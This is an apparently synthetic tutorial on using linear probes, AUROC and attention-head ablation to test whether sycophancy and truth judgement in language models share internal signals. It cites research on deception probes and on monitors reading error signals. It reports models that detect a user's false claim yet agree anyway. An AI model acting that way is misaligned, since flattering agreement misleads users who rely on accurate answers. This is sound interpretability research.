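# Testing whether two behaviours share internal information: linear probes before and after attention-head ablation

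## Attention heads, linear probes and AUROC

Probing a language model before and after ablation can test whether two of its behaviours depend on the same internal information. One such pair is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the cost of accuracy, and judging whether statements are true or false. Suppose a user writes that they believe the capital of Australia is Sydney and asks whether that is correct, and the model says yes. Given the same claim as a bare statement, the model may well correctly answer that it is false. Probing can help test whether the model, while agreeing with the user, has the same internal signal of error that it uses to judge the bare statement.

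Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, set out two possible explanations for why a model agrees with users' false beliefs. In the first, "blind agreement", the model has learned to please users and does not distinguish their true beliefs from their false ones. In the second, the model registers the error through the same mechanism it uses for any false statement, but later parts of the network produce agreement anyway. If the first is right, training has to teach the model to make the distinction, whereas if the second is right, the signal already exists and a monitor might be able to read it.

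For each behaviour, Pandey built a contrast, which pairs a positive class of prompts with a negative one. The sycophancy prompts had the form "I believe the answer to 'q' is w. Am I correct?", where q was a trivia question and w was a right or wrong answer. The prompts in the other contrast asked whether a statement of the answer was true or false. They drew on different questions so that shared names could not make the two contrasts look falsely similar. After testing twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, Pandey concluded that the same small set of attention heads carries the error signal in both settings. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) had instead found limited overlap between their sycophancy direction and "truthful" directions from earlier work, and inferred that the mechanisms are related but distinct.

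To test whether two behaviours share internal information, this method trains a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, for each behaviour, then switches off chosen attention heads and measures how far each probe's AUROC falls. Pandey ran parts of this test, using probes on the intact model and measuring how ablating heads affected the model's answers. Genadi and colleagues trained probes and then pushed activations along the probes' directions, which is a different intervention from ablation.

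### What one head adds to the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every attention head and multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds its output. An attention head copies information between token positions, and an MLP is a small network that transforms each position separately. Each layer has one MLP and several heads. Google's Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads in all, and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120.

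Since components only ever add to the stream, its value at layer L is a sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, obtain by unrolling the layers one by one. At a given token position,

h = e + Σ a(k, j) + Σ m(k)

Here e is the embedding, a(k, j) is the vector that head j of layer k writes, m(k) is the vector that the MLP of layer k writes, and both sums run over layers 1 to L. A component can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding the negative of that contribution.

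The output of a single head has a simple form, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out in full. At position t the head compares a "query" vector, computed from the residual stream at t, with a "key" vector from each position up to and including t. A softmax turns the comparisons into attention weights α₁ to αₜ, which are positive and sum to one. The head then takes the weighted average of the stream at those positions and passes it through two learned matrices:

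a = W_O W_V (α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₜxₜ)

The vectors x₁ to xₜ are the residual stream as it enters the layer. W_V compresses their average to the head's much smaller dimension, and W_O expands the result back to full width. A head can therefore write only into a small subspace of the residual stream, but the information it writes may come from many tokens back. In the Sydney example, a head at the end of the prompt can bring forward information computed at the word "Sydney".

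The stream at layer L contains no output from heads in later layers, so ablating a head in layer 20 cannot affect a probe at layer 15. Ablating a head removes its own term from the sum and also changes later terms, because later heads and MLPs compute their outputs from a stream that includes the earlier ones.

The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling that each component applies to the stream before reading it. Barez and colleagues treat this rescaling as little more than a reweighting of the contributions for a fixed input. A more serious limitation is that some recent models, including DeepSeek's V4-Pro, replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones and learned mixing between them. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not apply directly to models with several.

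### The linear probe

A linear probe, as the term applies here, is a logistic-regression classifier trained on activations to tell two classes of prompt apart. It takes the residual-stream vector h at one layer and one token position and computes a score

z = w·h + b

where w is a vector of learned weights, as long as h, and b is a single learned number. The function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the score into a probability that the prompt belongs to the positive class. Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, while the language model itself stays fixed.

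Ferrando and colleagues trace probing to two 2015 papers in language processing, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, and to a 2016 paper in computer vision by Alain and Bengio. Alain and Bengio used linear classifiers, which they called "probes", to measure how well task-relevant information could be read from different layers.

Because the probe is linear, substituting the sum above for h gives z = b + w·e + Σ w·a(k, j) + Σ w·m(k). Each head therefore adds its own term, w·a(k, j), to the score. A head whose output is at right angles to w adds nothing directly, however large that output is.

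A high score on the training prompts means very little. The residual stream of Llama-2-7B has 4,096 dimensions at each position, so with only a few hundred prompts, a flat boundary will almost always separate the classes, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore evaluate the probe on held-out prompts, and closely related prompts need to stay on the same side of the split. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026), which probed models that answer questions about images, kept all queries about one image together. In the sycophancy case, the corresponding precaution is to keep the right-answer and wrong-answer versions of a trivia question together.

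A clean train-test split does not stop a probe from learning some other difference between the classes. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of whether models recognise deception, reports held-out scores on one dataset but warns that the deception label coincided almost exactly with the condition under which the model generated the response, so the probe might have picked up the condition instead.

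Regularisation is a penalty on large weights, usually a constant times the squared length of w. Its familiar purpose is to stop the probe from fitting noise, but it also affects which directions the probe relies on. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, worked this out for probes that predict a number by least squares. Along any principal direction of the activations, the fitted weight is

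weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

with λ the penalty and n the number of examples. With λ at zero, a direction along which the activations hardly vary gets a huge weight from a trace of chance correlation. The penalty puts a floor under the denominator.

Emneby and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts about people's birth years. The unregularised probe had a smaller prediction error than a regularised one, 0.067 against 0.251. They then took the activation's component along each probe's direction from one person's prompt and put it into another's, which should move the model's predicted decade of birth towards the first person's. Using the unregularised probe's direction left the model's error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention, while using the regularised probe's direction reduced it to 7.1. They had chosen the regularisation penalty for its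 effect under intervention, and they used least squares rather than logistic regression, so the numbers do not carry over directly to logistic probes. However, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related result for a logistic probe of truth, where regularisation strongly affected which internal features received the largest weights. Two probes can therefore have the same AUROC on the intact model but use different directions, so ablating a head may damage only one of them.

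The experimenter also has to choose a layer and a token position. Pandey read activations at the last token of the prompt, after the model has processed the whole claim but before it starts to answer. Pandey used the difference between class means as the direction, which is simpler than logistic regression. Two studies of deception read activations from the response instead. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) used the last response token, fitted a probe at every layer, and set the penalty by three-fold cross-validation. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) used layer 20 and averaged over all but the final five response tokens.

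Probe accuracy can depend heavily on the layer. Genadi and colleagues found that accuracy at distinguishing sycophantic from non-sycophantic responses in Gemma-3 rose through the early layers to 99.6% at layer 15. Choosing the best layer on the same prompts used for the reported score inflates that score, so *Confidently Deceptive* selected the layer and penalty within each training fold. A low score does not show that the information is missing, because information can be present without being linearly decodable. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes this distinction and cites a non-linear probe that recovered syntactic structure more accurately than comparable linear probes.

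### AUROC as a ranking probability

AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positives scoring above a threshold against the share of negatives scoring above it, as the threshold is lowered. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, interpreted the area for medical tests as the probability that a randomly chosen diseased subject ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a probe, it is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Below 0.5, negatives tend to score above positives, so a probe at 0.1 separates the classes as well as one at 0.9 if its sign is reversed.

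The area under the ROC curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example outranks a randomly chosen negative one. Each time the threshold passes a negative, the curve moves one step to the right, and its height at that step is the share of positives that outrank that negative. Adding up the areas under these steps gives the average share over all the negatives, which is that probability.

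We can calculate AUROC by hand for a few examples. Suppose three positive prompts have scores of 2.0, 0.9 and 0.4, and three negative prompts have scores of 1.1, 0.3 and −0.5. We compare every positive with every negative, and record 1 if the positive scores higher, 0 if it scores lower and one half if they tie.

| | Negative, 1.1 | Negative, 0.3 | Negative, −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
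| Positive, 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive, 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Seven of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

Adding 5 to every score makes the positives 7.0, 5.9 and 5.4 and the negatives 6.1, 5.3 and 4.5. The table does not change, because (p + c) − (n + c) = p − n for any positive score p, negative score n and constant c. Accuracy, however, falls. A cut-off at zero classifies four of the six prompts correctly before the shift but only three after it, because all six then count as positive. If an ablation moved every score by the same amount, accuracy could fall sharply while the probe still separated the classes as well as before.

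Applying the same strictly increasing function to every score, such as halving them all, leaves the AUROC unchanged, as *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) notes. Ablating a head can therefore remove much of the distance between the classes while barely changing the AUROC, provided few pairs change order. This is most likely when the AUROC starts near 1, as with the 0.999 that *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports for the smallest Gemma 3 model.

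The invariance requires the same change to every prompt's score. *When, Not How Much* (2026) points out that, for forecasts, transforming groups of scores differently can change their pooled ranking. In the example, lowering only the positive prompts' scores by 0.5 gives 1.5, 0.4 and −0.1. This puts one more pair out of order and lowers the AUROC to 6/9, or 0.67.

### Ablation, and why a probe needs it

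Ablating a head means replacing its output with a fixed value while the rest of the model runs as usual. The replacement can be zeros (zero ablation) or the head's average output over a reference set of prompts (mean ablation). Barez and colleagues define the effect of such an intervention as a measure's value on the normal run minus its value on the altered run. Most studies base this measure on the model's answers, but the test described here uses the probes' AUROC over a whole set of prompts.

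Without an intervention, a probe establishes only a correlation between activations and labels. Fedzechkina and colleagues showed models an image and asked for a one-word answer on whether it contained a particular object. Their probes on the residual stream recovered the colours and number of the other objects with near-ceiling accuracy, though the question did not concern them. Genadi and colleagues' probes on Gemma-3's MLP outputs reached 97.3% accuracy, but steering the model along an MLP probe's direction left it with 39.6% correct answers after a user's challenge, slightly worse than the 42.6% without steering.

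## What it can mean for two behaviours to share a substrate

The substrate of a behaviour is whatever the behaviour depends on inside the model, which can mean components, such as attention heads, or the information they carry. This difference may explain why Pandey reached a different conclusion from Genadi and colleagues, since Pandey relied mainly on heads and Genadi and colleagues on directions. Both could be right because, as Pandey points out, sharing components does not imply sharing directions, or vice versa.

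### Four claims and their measurements

The word "shared" can stand for at least four claims.

| Claim | What it means for sycophancy and truth judgement | Measurement that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Same heads | Certain heads matter for both behaviours | Head overlap, or a joint drop |
| Same direction | Those heads write along one direction in both cases | Cosine between directions, or probe transfer |
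| Same variable | The direction stands for the same thing in both cases, such as "this statement is wrong" | Matched changes of content |
| Same use | Later parts of the model use that variable in both cases | Intervention on behaviour |

A joint drop is a fall in AUROC for both behaviours when the experimenter ablates the same heads. Researchers measure head overlap by ranking all heads by importance for each behaviour and counting those near the top of both lists. The result depends on how they measure importance. Pandey ranked heads by how much their output differs between positive and negative prompts. In Gemma-3-27B, eight of the top 15 heads for sycophancy were also in the top 15 for judging statements, but the directions the top 20 heads wrote for the two behaviours had a mean cosine of only 0.06. Pandey attributes this to heads in the first layer, whose outputs are about 100 times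 larger than those in other layers and so dominate any ranking by size.

The cosine between two directions is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Probe transfer means testing a probe trained on one behaviour's contrast on the other behaviour's contrast. The two measurements can disagree. Suppose a probe's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s in each class, and the class means are a distance m apart. Then

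AUROC = Φ(m / (s√2))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Now suppose activations have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the mean activations of behaviour B's two classes are 20 apart. A probe for behaviour A whose direction has a cosine of only 0.1 with the line between those means still separates them by 2. Its AUROC on B's contrast is Φ(2/√2), or 0.92. Pandey found a similar mismatch. Probes trained on the full residual stream for the two behaviours had weight vectors with a cosine of about 0.1, but within a smaller subspace, a sycophancy direction still separated false statements from true ones in Gemma-2-2B with an AUROC of 0.83.

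Even perfect transfer does not establish what the direction represents. If the wrong answers in both contrasts are more surprising than the right ones, a probe could transfer by tracking surprise. Matched sentences can test this by varying either truth or familiarity while holding the other fixed. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false but sounds familiar, while the same sentence with "Canberra" is true but may sound less familiar. The probe's output should vary with the truth of such sentences if it tracks error, and with their familiarity if it tracks surprise.

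*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) used matched changes to identify a variable in GPT-2 Small. The model completes sentences like "After John and Mary arrived, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that certain heads pass on a positional signal about the repeated name, but not what it encodes. Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of two attention layers at the repeated name with outputs from altered prompts. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the right name survived, on a scale where zeroing those outputs gives 0%. Changing the names and adding filler text, while keeping the repeated name on the same side of "and", preserved 93% of the preference. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. The signal mostly encodes whether the repeated name first came before or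 after "and". To compare two behaviours, an experimenter would make the same changes in both contrasts and check whether the signal responds to the same ones.

Testing whether two behaviours use the same variable requires changing that variable inside the model and observing both behaviours. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) tests this for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. The three lay along distinct directions, and steering the model along one direction changed the corresponding behaviour without disrupting the others. This is evidence against a single variable driving all three, at least among the linear directions the study examined. The same attention heads could still write all three directions.

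### One head, two directions

A small constructed example shows how two behaviours can depend on the same head without having any information in common. Suppose one head writes a·u + b·v into the residual stream, where u and v are orthogonal vectors of length 1. The stream after that head's layer is

h = r + a·u + b·v

where r is everything the other components have written. In behaviour A's contrast, a is +1 for positive prompts and −1 for negative ones, while b stays fixed. In behaviour B's contrast, b is +1 or −1 and a stays fixed. Let r contain nothing about either label, only random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction.

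The best linear probe for A has direction u and score u·r + a, and the best one for B has direction v and score v·r + b. The class means are 2 apart in each case, so the AUROC is Φ(2/(0.5√2)), or 0.998.

Zeroing the head leaves only r, and both probes fall to chance. New probes trained on the ablated model would also perform at chance, because r contains no information about the labels. Projection ablation instead removes one direction from the stream and leaves the heads running. Removing u replaces h with h − (u·h)u, so the A probe gives every prompt the same score and its AUROC is 0.5. The B probe's score does not change, because v·u = 0.

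| | AUROC of A's probe | AUROC of B's probe |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Head zeroed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only u removed | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| Each probe tested on the other's contrast | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The joint drop is as large as it could be, yet a says nothing about b. Only the claim about heads is true here.

Real directions are rarely exactly orthogonal. If the cosine between u and v is c, removing u multiplies the separation between B's classes by 1 − c² and the random variation by √(1 − c²). With a cosine of 0.8, B's AUROC falls only from 0.998 to about 0.96. Removing A's direction may therefore lower B's AUROC only slightly, even when the two directions are closely aligned.

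Heads with several roles seem to be common. Kissane and colleagues examined all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small through the ten learned features most strongly associated with each. They found only 14 heads whose features were all closely related, and estimated that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs. The estimate relied on human judgement of a sample of features in a small model, but they checked one head by ablation. Ablating it had a larger effect than ablating any other head in its layer, both on copying digits from earlier in the text and on completing web addresses. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found a head in Llama-3.1-8B whose output corresponds to words like "cities" when the prompt asks for a capital, and to words like "companies" when it asks who makes a product. Pandey reports that agreeing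 with users' opinions involves the same head positions as factual sycophancy but an orthogonal direction.

Li and Subramani (2026) conclude in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that two tasks using different features in the same head will inevitably share that head. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) likewise argues that ablating a head with several functions shows that the head is important, but not what it does.

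### Different heads, one variable

In the reverse case, the two behaviours share the information but not the heads. Let x be +1 when a claim is wrong and −1 when it is right. Head 1 writes x·u on sycophancy prompts and nothing on true-or-false prompts, while head 2 does the opposite. This could happen if the two prompt formats put the claim in different places and each head attends to only one of those places.

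The two behaviours have no heads in common. Zeroing head 1 ruins the sycophancy probe and leaves the truth probe intact, while zeroing head 2 does the opposite. However, the two probe directions have a cosine of 1, each probe transfers to the other contrast, and removing the direction u ruins both probes. A later component that reads u could use the same variable for both behaviours. An experimenter who tested only single heads would wrongly conclude that the behaviours share nothing.

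Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, found something close to this in three models that process both images and text. They gave the models five tasks, such as counting objects, in a text version and an image version, and identified the heads and MLP neurons responsible for each. On average, the two versions shared only 18% of these components. The researchers then replaced some of the components used for each version with those used for the other. Performance changed little when they swapped the components that process the question or those that generate the answer, but fell greatly when they swapped those that process the image or the text data. Different components can therefore do the same job, though interchangeable components need not write along the same direction.

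Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested the subspace as well. Their prompts described what was in several boxes, added an object with an instruction such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and then asked what a box contained. In CodeLlama-13B, the heads that process the initial description and those that process the "put" instruction barely overlapped in the earlier stages. To find where the model encodes an object's position in the text, they searched for a subspace of the residual stream whose contents, when copied in from another prompt, could change the model's answer. The subspace fitted to objects from the description worked just as well for objects from the "put" instruction, and vice versa. The heads that pass the positional information on at the end of the prompt do partly overlap, so this is not a pure instance of the reverse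 case.

Attention heads and functions may also not match one to one. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) decomposes attention layers into smaller learned units and finds that about 25% of these units are spread across several heads. Ablating one of those heads would remove only part of such a unit.

### When reuse counts as sharing

Research on whether models reuse whole circuits across tasks began with *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023). A circuit is the set of components that together perform a task. They compared the name-completion task above with one in which GPT-2 Medium reads a list of coloured objects and must give the colour of one of them. They replaced each head's output with its output on a different prompt and traced the effect on later heads and on the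 answer. The two tasks shared 25 of the 32 most important heads (78%). In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word, and later "mover" heads copy a word from the prompt into the answer.

The overlap was much smaller for less similar tasks. Only four of the 18 components in the circuit for naming a year later than a given one also belonged to the coloured-objects circuit. The overlap between the two original tasks also shrank in larger models. Of the ten most important heads for each task, five were shared in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although several of the XL heads still acted as mover heads in both tasks. Merullo and colleagues suggest that larger models have more routes through the network, so two tasks are less likely to use exactly the same heads.

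A mover head copies a name in one task and a colour in the other, so the tasks share an operation but not its content. The same could be true of sycophancy and truth judgement. A head that carries the user's claim to the end of the prompt would help with both, and ablating it could make both probes fail even if the model detected the error in the claim separately for each behaviour. Li and Subramani criticise Merullo and colleagues on these grounds, since a component may recur because the tasks share an algorithm or simply because every task needs it. They also acknowledge that general-purpose components may be part of how models generalise, which would make reuse worth studying in itself.

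Merullo and colleagues had evidence beyond the overlap. In the name task, three "inhibition" heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, and another head lowers the probability of whatever it attends to. These four heads did not contribute usefully to the colour task, where the model was right only 49.6% of the time. Forcing them to attend to the wrong colours raised accuracy to 93.7%, and the mover heads attended less to those colours, as expected from the name circuit. The later heads can therefore use the same kind of signal in both tasks. But the model did not supply a useful signal in the colour task without the intervention, so the experiment does not show that it ordinarily uses the same signal in both.

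Yang and colleagues offer a stricter test of whether reused heads carry the same information. They studied heads whose outputs correspond to words describing the task, and compared prompts that state the task with prompts that give examples of it. On average, the two styles shared 73% of these heads. They then inserted the heads' average outputs from each style into prompts such as "Japan:", which do not specify a task. Outputs from either style improved the model's answers by similar amounts. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect when inserted at the same heads, even though the two tasks shared some heads.

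Reuse of the same heads counts as sharing information when their outputs can be exchanged between the two behaviours in this way and outputs from a related task don't work as substitutes. For sycophancy, one could take the heads' outputs from true-or-false prompts with wrong claims and insert them while the model processes prompts where the user's belief is correct. If the heads carry a common error signal, the model should become more likely to disagree with the user. Outputs from prompts with correct claims should not have this effect.

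### What a joint drop can support alone

A joint drop can support only one of the four claims, the one about heads. If zeroing one head lowers both AUROCs, and a control behaviour shows that the ablation has not just damaged the model in general, then both probes depend on that head's output, either directly or through later components. The AUROCs measure only how well the probes classify, so showing that the head also affects the model's behaviour requires measuring its answers.

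The conclusion is even weaker if the experimenter ablates several heads at once. Suppose head 1 writes only a·u and head 2 writes only b·v. Zeroing both heads ruins both probes, although neither head matters for both behaviours. Ablating the heads one at a time would reveal this, unless other heads carry the same information and compensate for the loss.

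## The test step by step, with a worked example

The test finds the heads that matter most for each of two behaviours, A and B, then switches off each set of heads and measures the damage to both probes. With sycophancy as A and truth judgement as B, an experimenter would:

1. build a contrast for each behaviour, drawing on different questions for each;
2. choose a layer and a token position at which to read the residual stream;
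3. train probe A on A's contrast and probe B on B's, and measure both AUROCs on held-out prompts;
4. rank all heads by their importance for A, using only A's prompts, and take the top k as the set S_A, then do the same with B's prompts to get S_B;
5. zero the heads in S_A, run the held-out prompts again and recompute both AUROCs, then restore those heads and do the same with S_B;
6. enter the results in a table with a row for each set of heads and a column for each probe.

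The drop for a probe P when the experimenter zeroes a set of heads S is

drop(P, S) = AUROC of P on the intact model − AUROC of P with S zeroed

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, defines the effect of removing a set of heads in the same way, but uses benchmark scores instead of AUROC.

The evidence for sharing comes from the two off-diagonal cells of the table, S_A on probe B and S_B on probe A. The experimenter chose the S_A heads for their importance to A, without using B's prompts, so a fall in probe A's AUROC under S_A is unsurprising. If zeroing S_A also lowers probe B's AUROC, at least some of the heads that matter for A matter for B too. Step 5 keeps the probes fitted on the intact model, so it doesn't test whether refitted probes could still find the information.

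### Building the two contrasts

The positive and negative prompts in a contrast should differ only in the property under study. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built a deception contrast from 306 true facts. Each fact appeared twice as the assistant's reply, once after a system prompt describing an honest assistant and once after one describing a deceptive assistant. They cut the last five words of each fact so that the reply could still end truthfully or falsely. They read activations only from the reply, because the system prompt contains the label as a word.

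Despite careful design, a probe can score well on the sycophancy contrast by detecting only agreement. In each example, a professor states a belief, such as that Bishkek is in Germany, and asks what the assistant believes. The reply is sycophantic if it agrees with a false belief and candid if it states the truth. In 29% of the candid replies, the professor is right and the assistant agrees, so a probe that detected only agreement would get those wrong. It would still rank every sycophantic reply above the 71% of candid replies that disagree, and would tie on the rest. Ties count as half, so its AUROC would be 0.71 + 0.29/2, or 0.855.

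Bajwa and Poesio's best probe reached 0.976 on held-out replies, which is more than agreement alone could achieve if those replies had the same mix. But they acknowledge that they did not test how well their probes separate sycophantic from genuine agreement. If a probe relied on agreement, zeroing a set of heads could remove all information about whether the professor was right and still leave the AUROC at 0.855, which would look like a moderate loss. Pandey's prompts avoid this problem because the wording is the same whether the user is right or wrong, and the probe reads activations before the model replies.

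Each behaviour's questions need to be split further into three groups, one for training the probe, one for ranking the heads and one for measuring the AUROC. Ranking and measuring on the same prompts favours heads that happened to matter for those prompts. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) used separate prompts for the two steps in a study of a copying task in GPT-2 small. Ranked by effect, the model's 144 heads came in nearly the same order on both sets of prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.974. A noisier measure or a smaller set of prompts could give a much less stable ranking.

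A single probe trained to tell A's prompts from B's would measure what distinguishes the behaviours, so a fall in its AUROC after ablation would not be evidence of sharing. Suppose the residual stream contains e·u + f·v, where e is +1 for wrong claims and −1 for right ones, and f is +1 for sycophancy prompts and −1 for true-or-false prompts. Half the claims in each group are wrong, so e is unrelated to the group and the probe has to rely on v. Zeroing a head that writes the shared error signal e·u would not lower the probe's AUROC, but zeroing a head that writes f·v would, even though f is what the two behaviours do not have in common.

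### Choosing the layer and position

Both probes should read the same layer, and the heads under test must not come after it. Otherwise a cell of the table might show no drop only because the zeroed heads come after the layer the probe reads.

Picking the best layer for each behaviour separately can easily produce a misleading result. Bajwa and Poesio chose the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC among the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which was layer 12 for deception and layer 19 for sycophancy. With those layers, zeroing sycophancy heads in layers 13 to 19 could not affect the deception probe, while zeroing deception heads in layer 12 or earlier could affect both probes. The results might then suggest that sycophancy depends on deception's heads and not the reverse, whatever the model did. Layer 19 would work for both behaviours, because the AUROC for deception stayed at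 0.996 or higher from layer 11 to 20.

To test transfer between the two behaviours, Pandey used probes at a layer fixed in advance at 85% of the model's depth, which was layer 22 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B. Fixing the layer in advance prevents the experimenter from picking one that happens to give the result they want.

The best token position depends on where the two classes differ. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy contrast, the replies followed a template and usually differed only in the last word. Probes that read the last token did better than probes that averaged over the whole reply. Averaging did better for a contrast between high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, where the evidence was spread over the whole text. Pandey used the last token of the prompt, which suits both the sycophancy and truth-judgement contrasts.

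### Ranking and zeroing the heads

One way to rank heads uses the probe's own weights. Each head adds w·a to the probe's score, so its direct contribution to separating the classes is

w·(ā⁺ − ā⁻)

where ā⁺ and ā⁻ are the head's average outputs on positive and negative prompts. Many researchers standardise activations before training a probe, dividing each dimension by its standard deviation. In that case, each weight has to be divided by the same standard deviation before it enters this formula. *Refit the Probe* (2026) points out that ablating the unconverted direction removes a different direction from the one the probe scored.

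This ranking takes little compute but misses heads that affect the probe only through later components. Zeroing each head and recording the drop in AUROC would capture those effects, but it requires a separate run for every head, or 1,024 runs for Llama-3.1-8B. Genadi and colleagues instead trained a probe on each head's output and ranked the heads by accuracy. This identifies heads whose output contains the information, even if the residual-stream probe does not use it.

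The experimenter also chooses how many heads to select. Pandey used the square root of the total number of heads, rounded up, so that two random sets of that size would share about one head. For Gemma-2-2B, that meant 15 of 208 heads.

*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) ranks heads by selectivity, which is the damage to the target task minus the largest damage to any other task. Selectivity helps find specialised heads, but it would spoil this test if B were among the other tasks, because it would exclude the heads that both behaviours use. To filter out heads that every task needs, an experimenter could subtract only the damage to control behaviours.

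Most implementations join the outputs of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiply it by a single output matrix. Zeroing a head's section of the vector before this multiplication removes that head. Afterwards, every entry mixes contributions from all the heads, so setting some entries to zero does not remove any one head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* compared a naive implementation with a corrected one that zeroes heads before the multiplication. The individual head effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

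*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* zeroes each head at every token position. This matters for a probe at the last token because a head may write information at an earlier position that a later head then copies forward.

Zeroing heads together can also have a much larger effect than zeroing them separately. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), zeroing four heads in a transformer's first layer lowered accuracy on a test task from 0.843 to 0.151, a fall of 0.692. The falls from zeroing the same heads one at a time add up to only 0.366. Zeroing four other heads from that layer together, as a control, left accuracy at 0.847. The experiment measured accuracy on a single task, so it corresponds to one column of the table. But it suggests that an experimenter who tests heads only one at a time may miss a dependence on the group.

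### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose S_A and S_B each contain 20 heads, and the experimenter also zeroes 20 random heads. The control behaviour is an unrelated contrast, such as positive versus negative film reviews, with its own probe. A dash marks an omitted measurement.

| Heads zeroed | AUROC of probe A | AUROC of probe B | AUROC of control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
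| None | 0.983 | 0.961 | 0.983 |
| S_A | 0.760 | 0.802 | 0.972 |
| S_B | 0.856 | 0.714 | – |
| Random | 0.976 | 0.948 | – |

Zeroing S_A lowers probe A's AUROC by 0.223, and zeroing S_B lowers probe B's by 0.247. These diagonal cells only confirm that the rankings found heads that matter. If probe A's AUROC had stayed near 0.983 after S_A was zeroed, either the ranking would have failed or other heads would have compensated. In either case, an unchanged AUROC for probe B would have been very little evidence about whether the two behaviours share information.

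Zeroing S_A lowers B's AUROC by 0.159, from 0.961 to 0.802. The experimenter chose these heads without using B's prompts, yet zeroing them lowers B's AUROC almost two-thirds as much as zeroing B's own heads does. Zeroing S_B lowers A's AUROC by 0.127, from 0.983 to 0.856. Each behaviour's probe therefore depends on heads that matter for the other behaviour.

Ablating the random heads lowers the AUROCs by only 0.007 and 0.013, so removing any 20 heads would not produce these results. The control probe's AUROC falls by 0.011 when S_A is ablated, which suggests that S_A is not simply a set of heads that every contrast depends on. The example has no such check for S_B, but a real test would need one, along with several random sets and confidence intervals for every cell.

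If S_A and S_B share most of their heads, the off-diagonal cells add little, because zeroing either set is almost the same experiment. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the 15 heads in Pandey's set for sycophancy were also in the set for judging statements. An experimenter can learn more by zeroing three groups separately: the shared heads, those only in S_A and those only in S_B. If zeroing the shared heads accounts for most of both off-diagonal drops, the dependence lies in heads that rank highly for both behaviours. If zeroing the heads found only in S_A also lowers B's AUROC, B depends on heads that its own ranking missed.

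### Other patterns in the table

Changing a few of the invented numbers gives three other patterns. The intact AUROCs are the same as before.

| Pattern | S_A on probe A | S_A on probe B | S_B on probe A | S_B on probe B | S_A on control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence both ways | 0.760 | 0.802 | 0.856 | 0.714 | 0.972 |
| One-way dependence | 0.760 | 0.948 | 0.856 | 0.714 | 0.972 |
| Separate substrates | 0.760 | 0.948 | 0.976 | 0.714 | 0.972 |
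| General damage | 0.760 | 0.802 | 0.856 | 0.714 | 0.856 |

In one-way dependence, zeroing S_A hurts B no more than zeroing random heads does, but zeroing S_B still hurts A. This could happen if the heads in S_B detect that a claim is wrong, and later heads in S_A combine that signal with the fact that the user believes the claim. Removing the later heads would leave truth judgement intact, while removing the earlier ones would harm both behaviours. An experimenter who ran only the S_A row would miss the connection.

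If the two behaviours have separate substrates, ablating the set of heads for one behaviour lowers the accuracy of only that behaviour's probe. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found this pattern with individual neurons rather than attention heads, across 46 tasks and six models. Removing the neurons most important for one language task lowered performance by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains.

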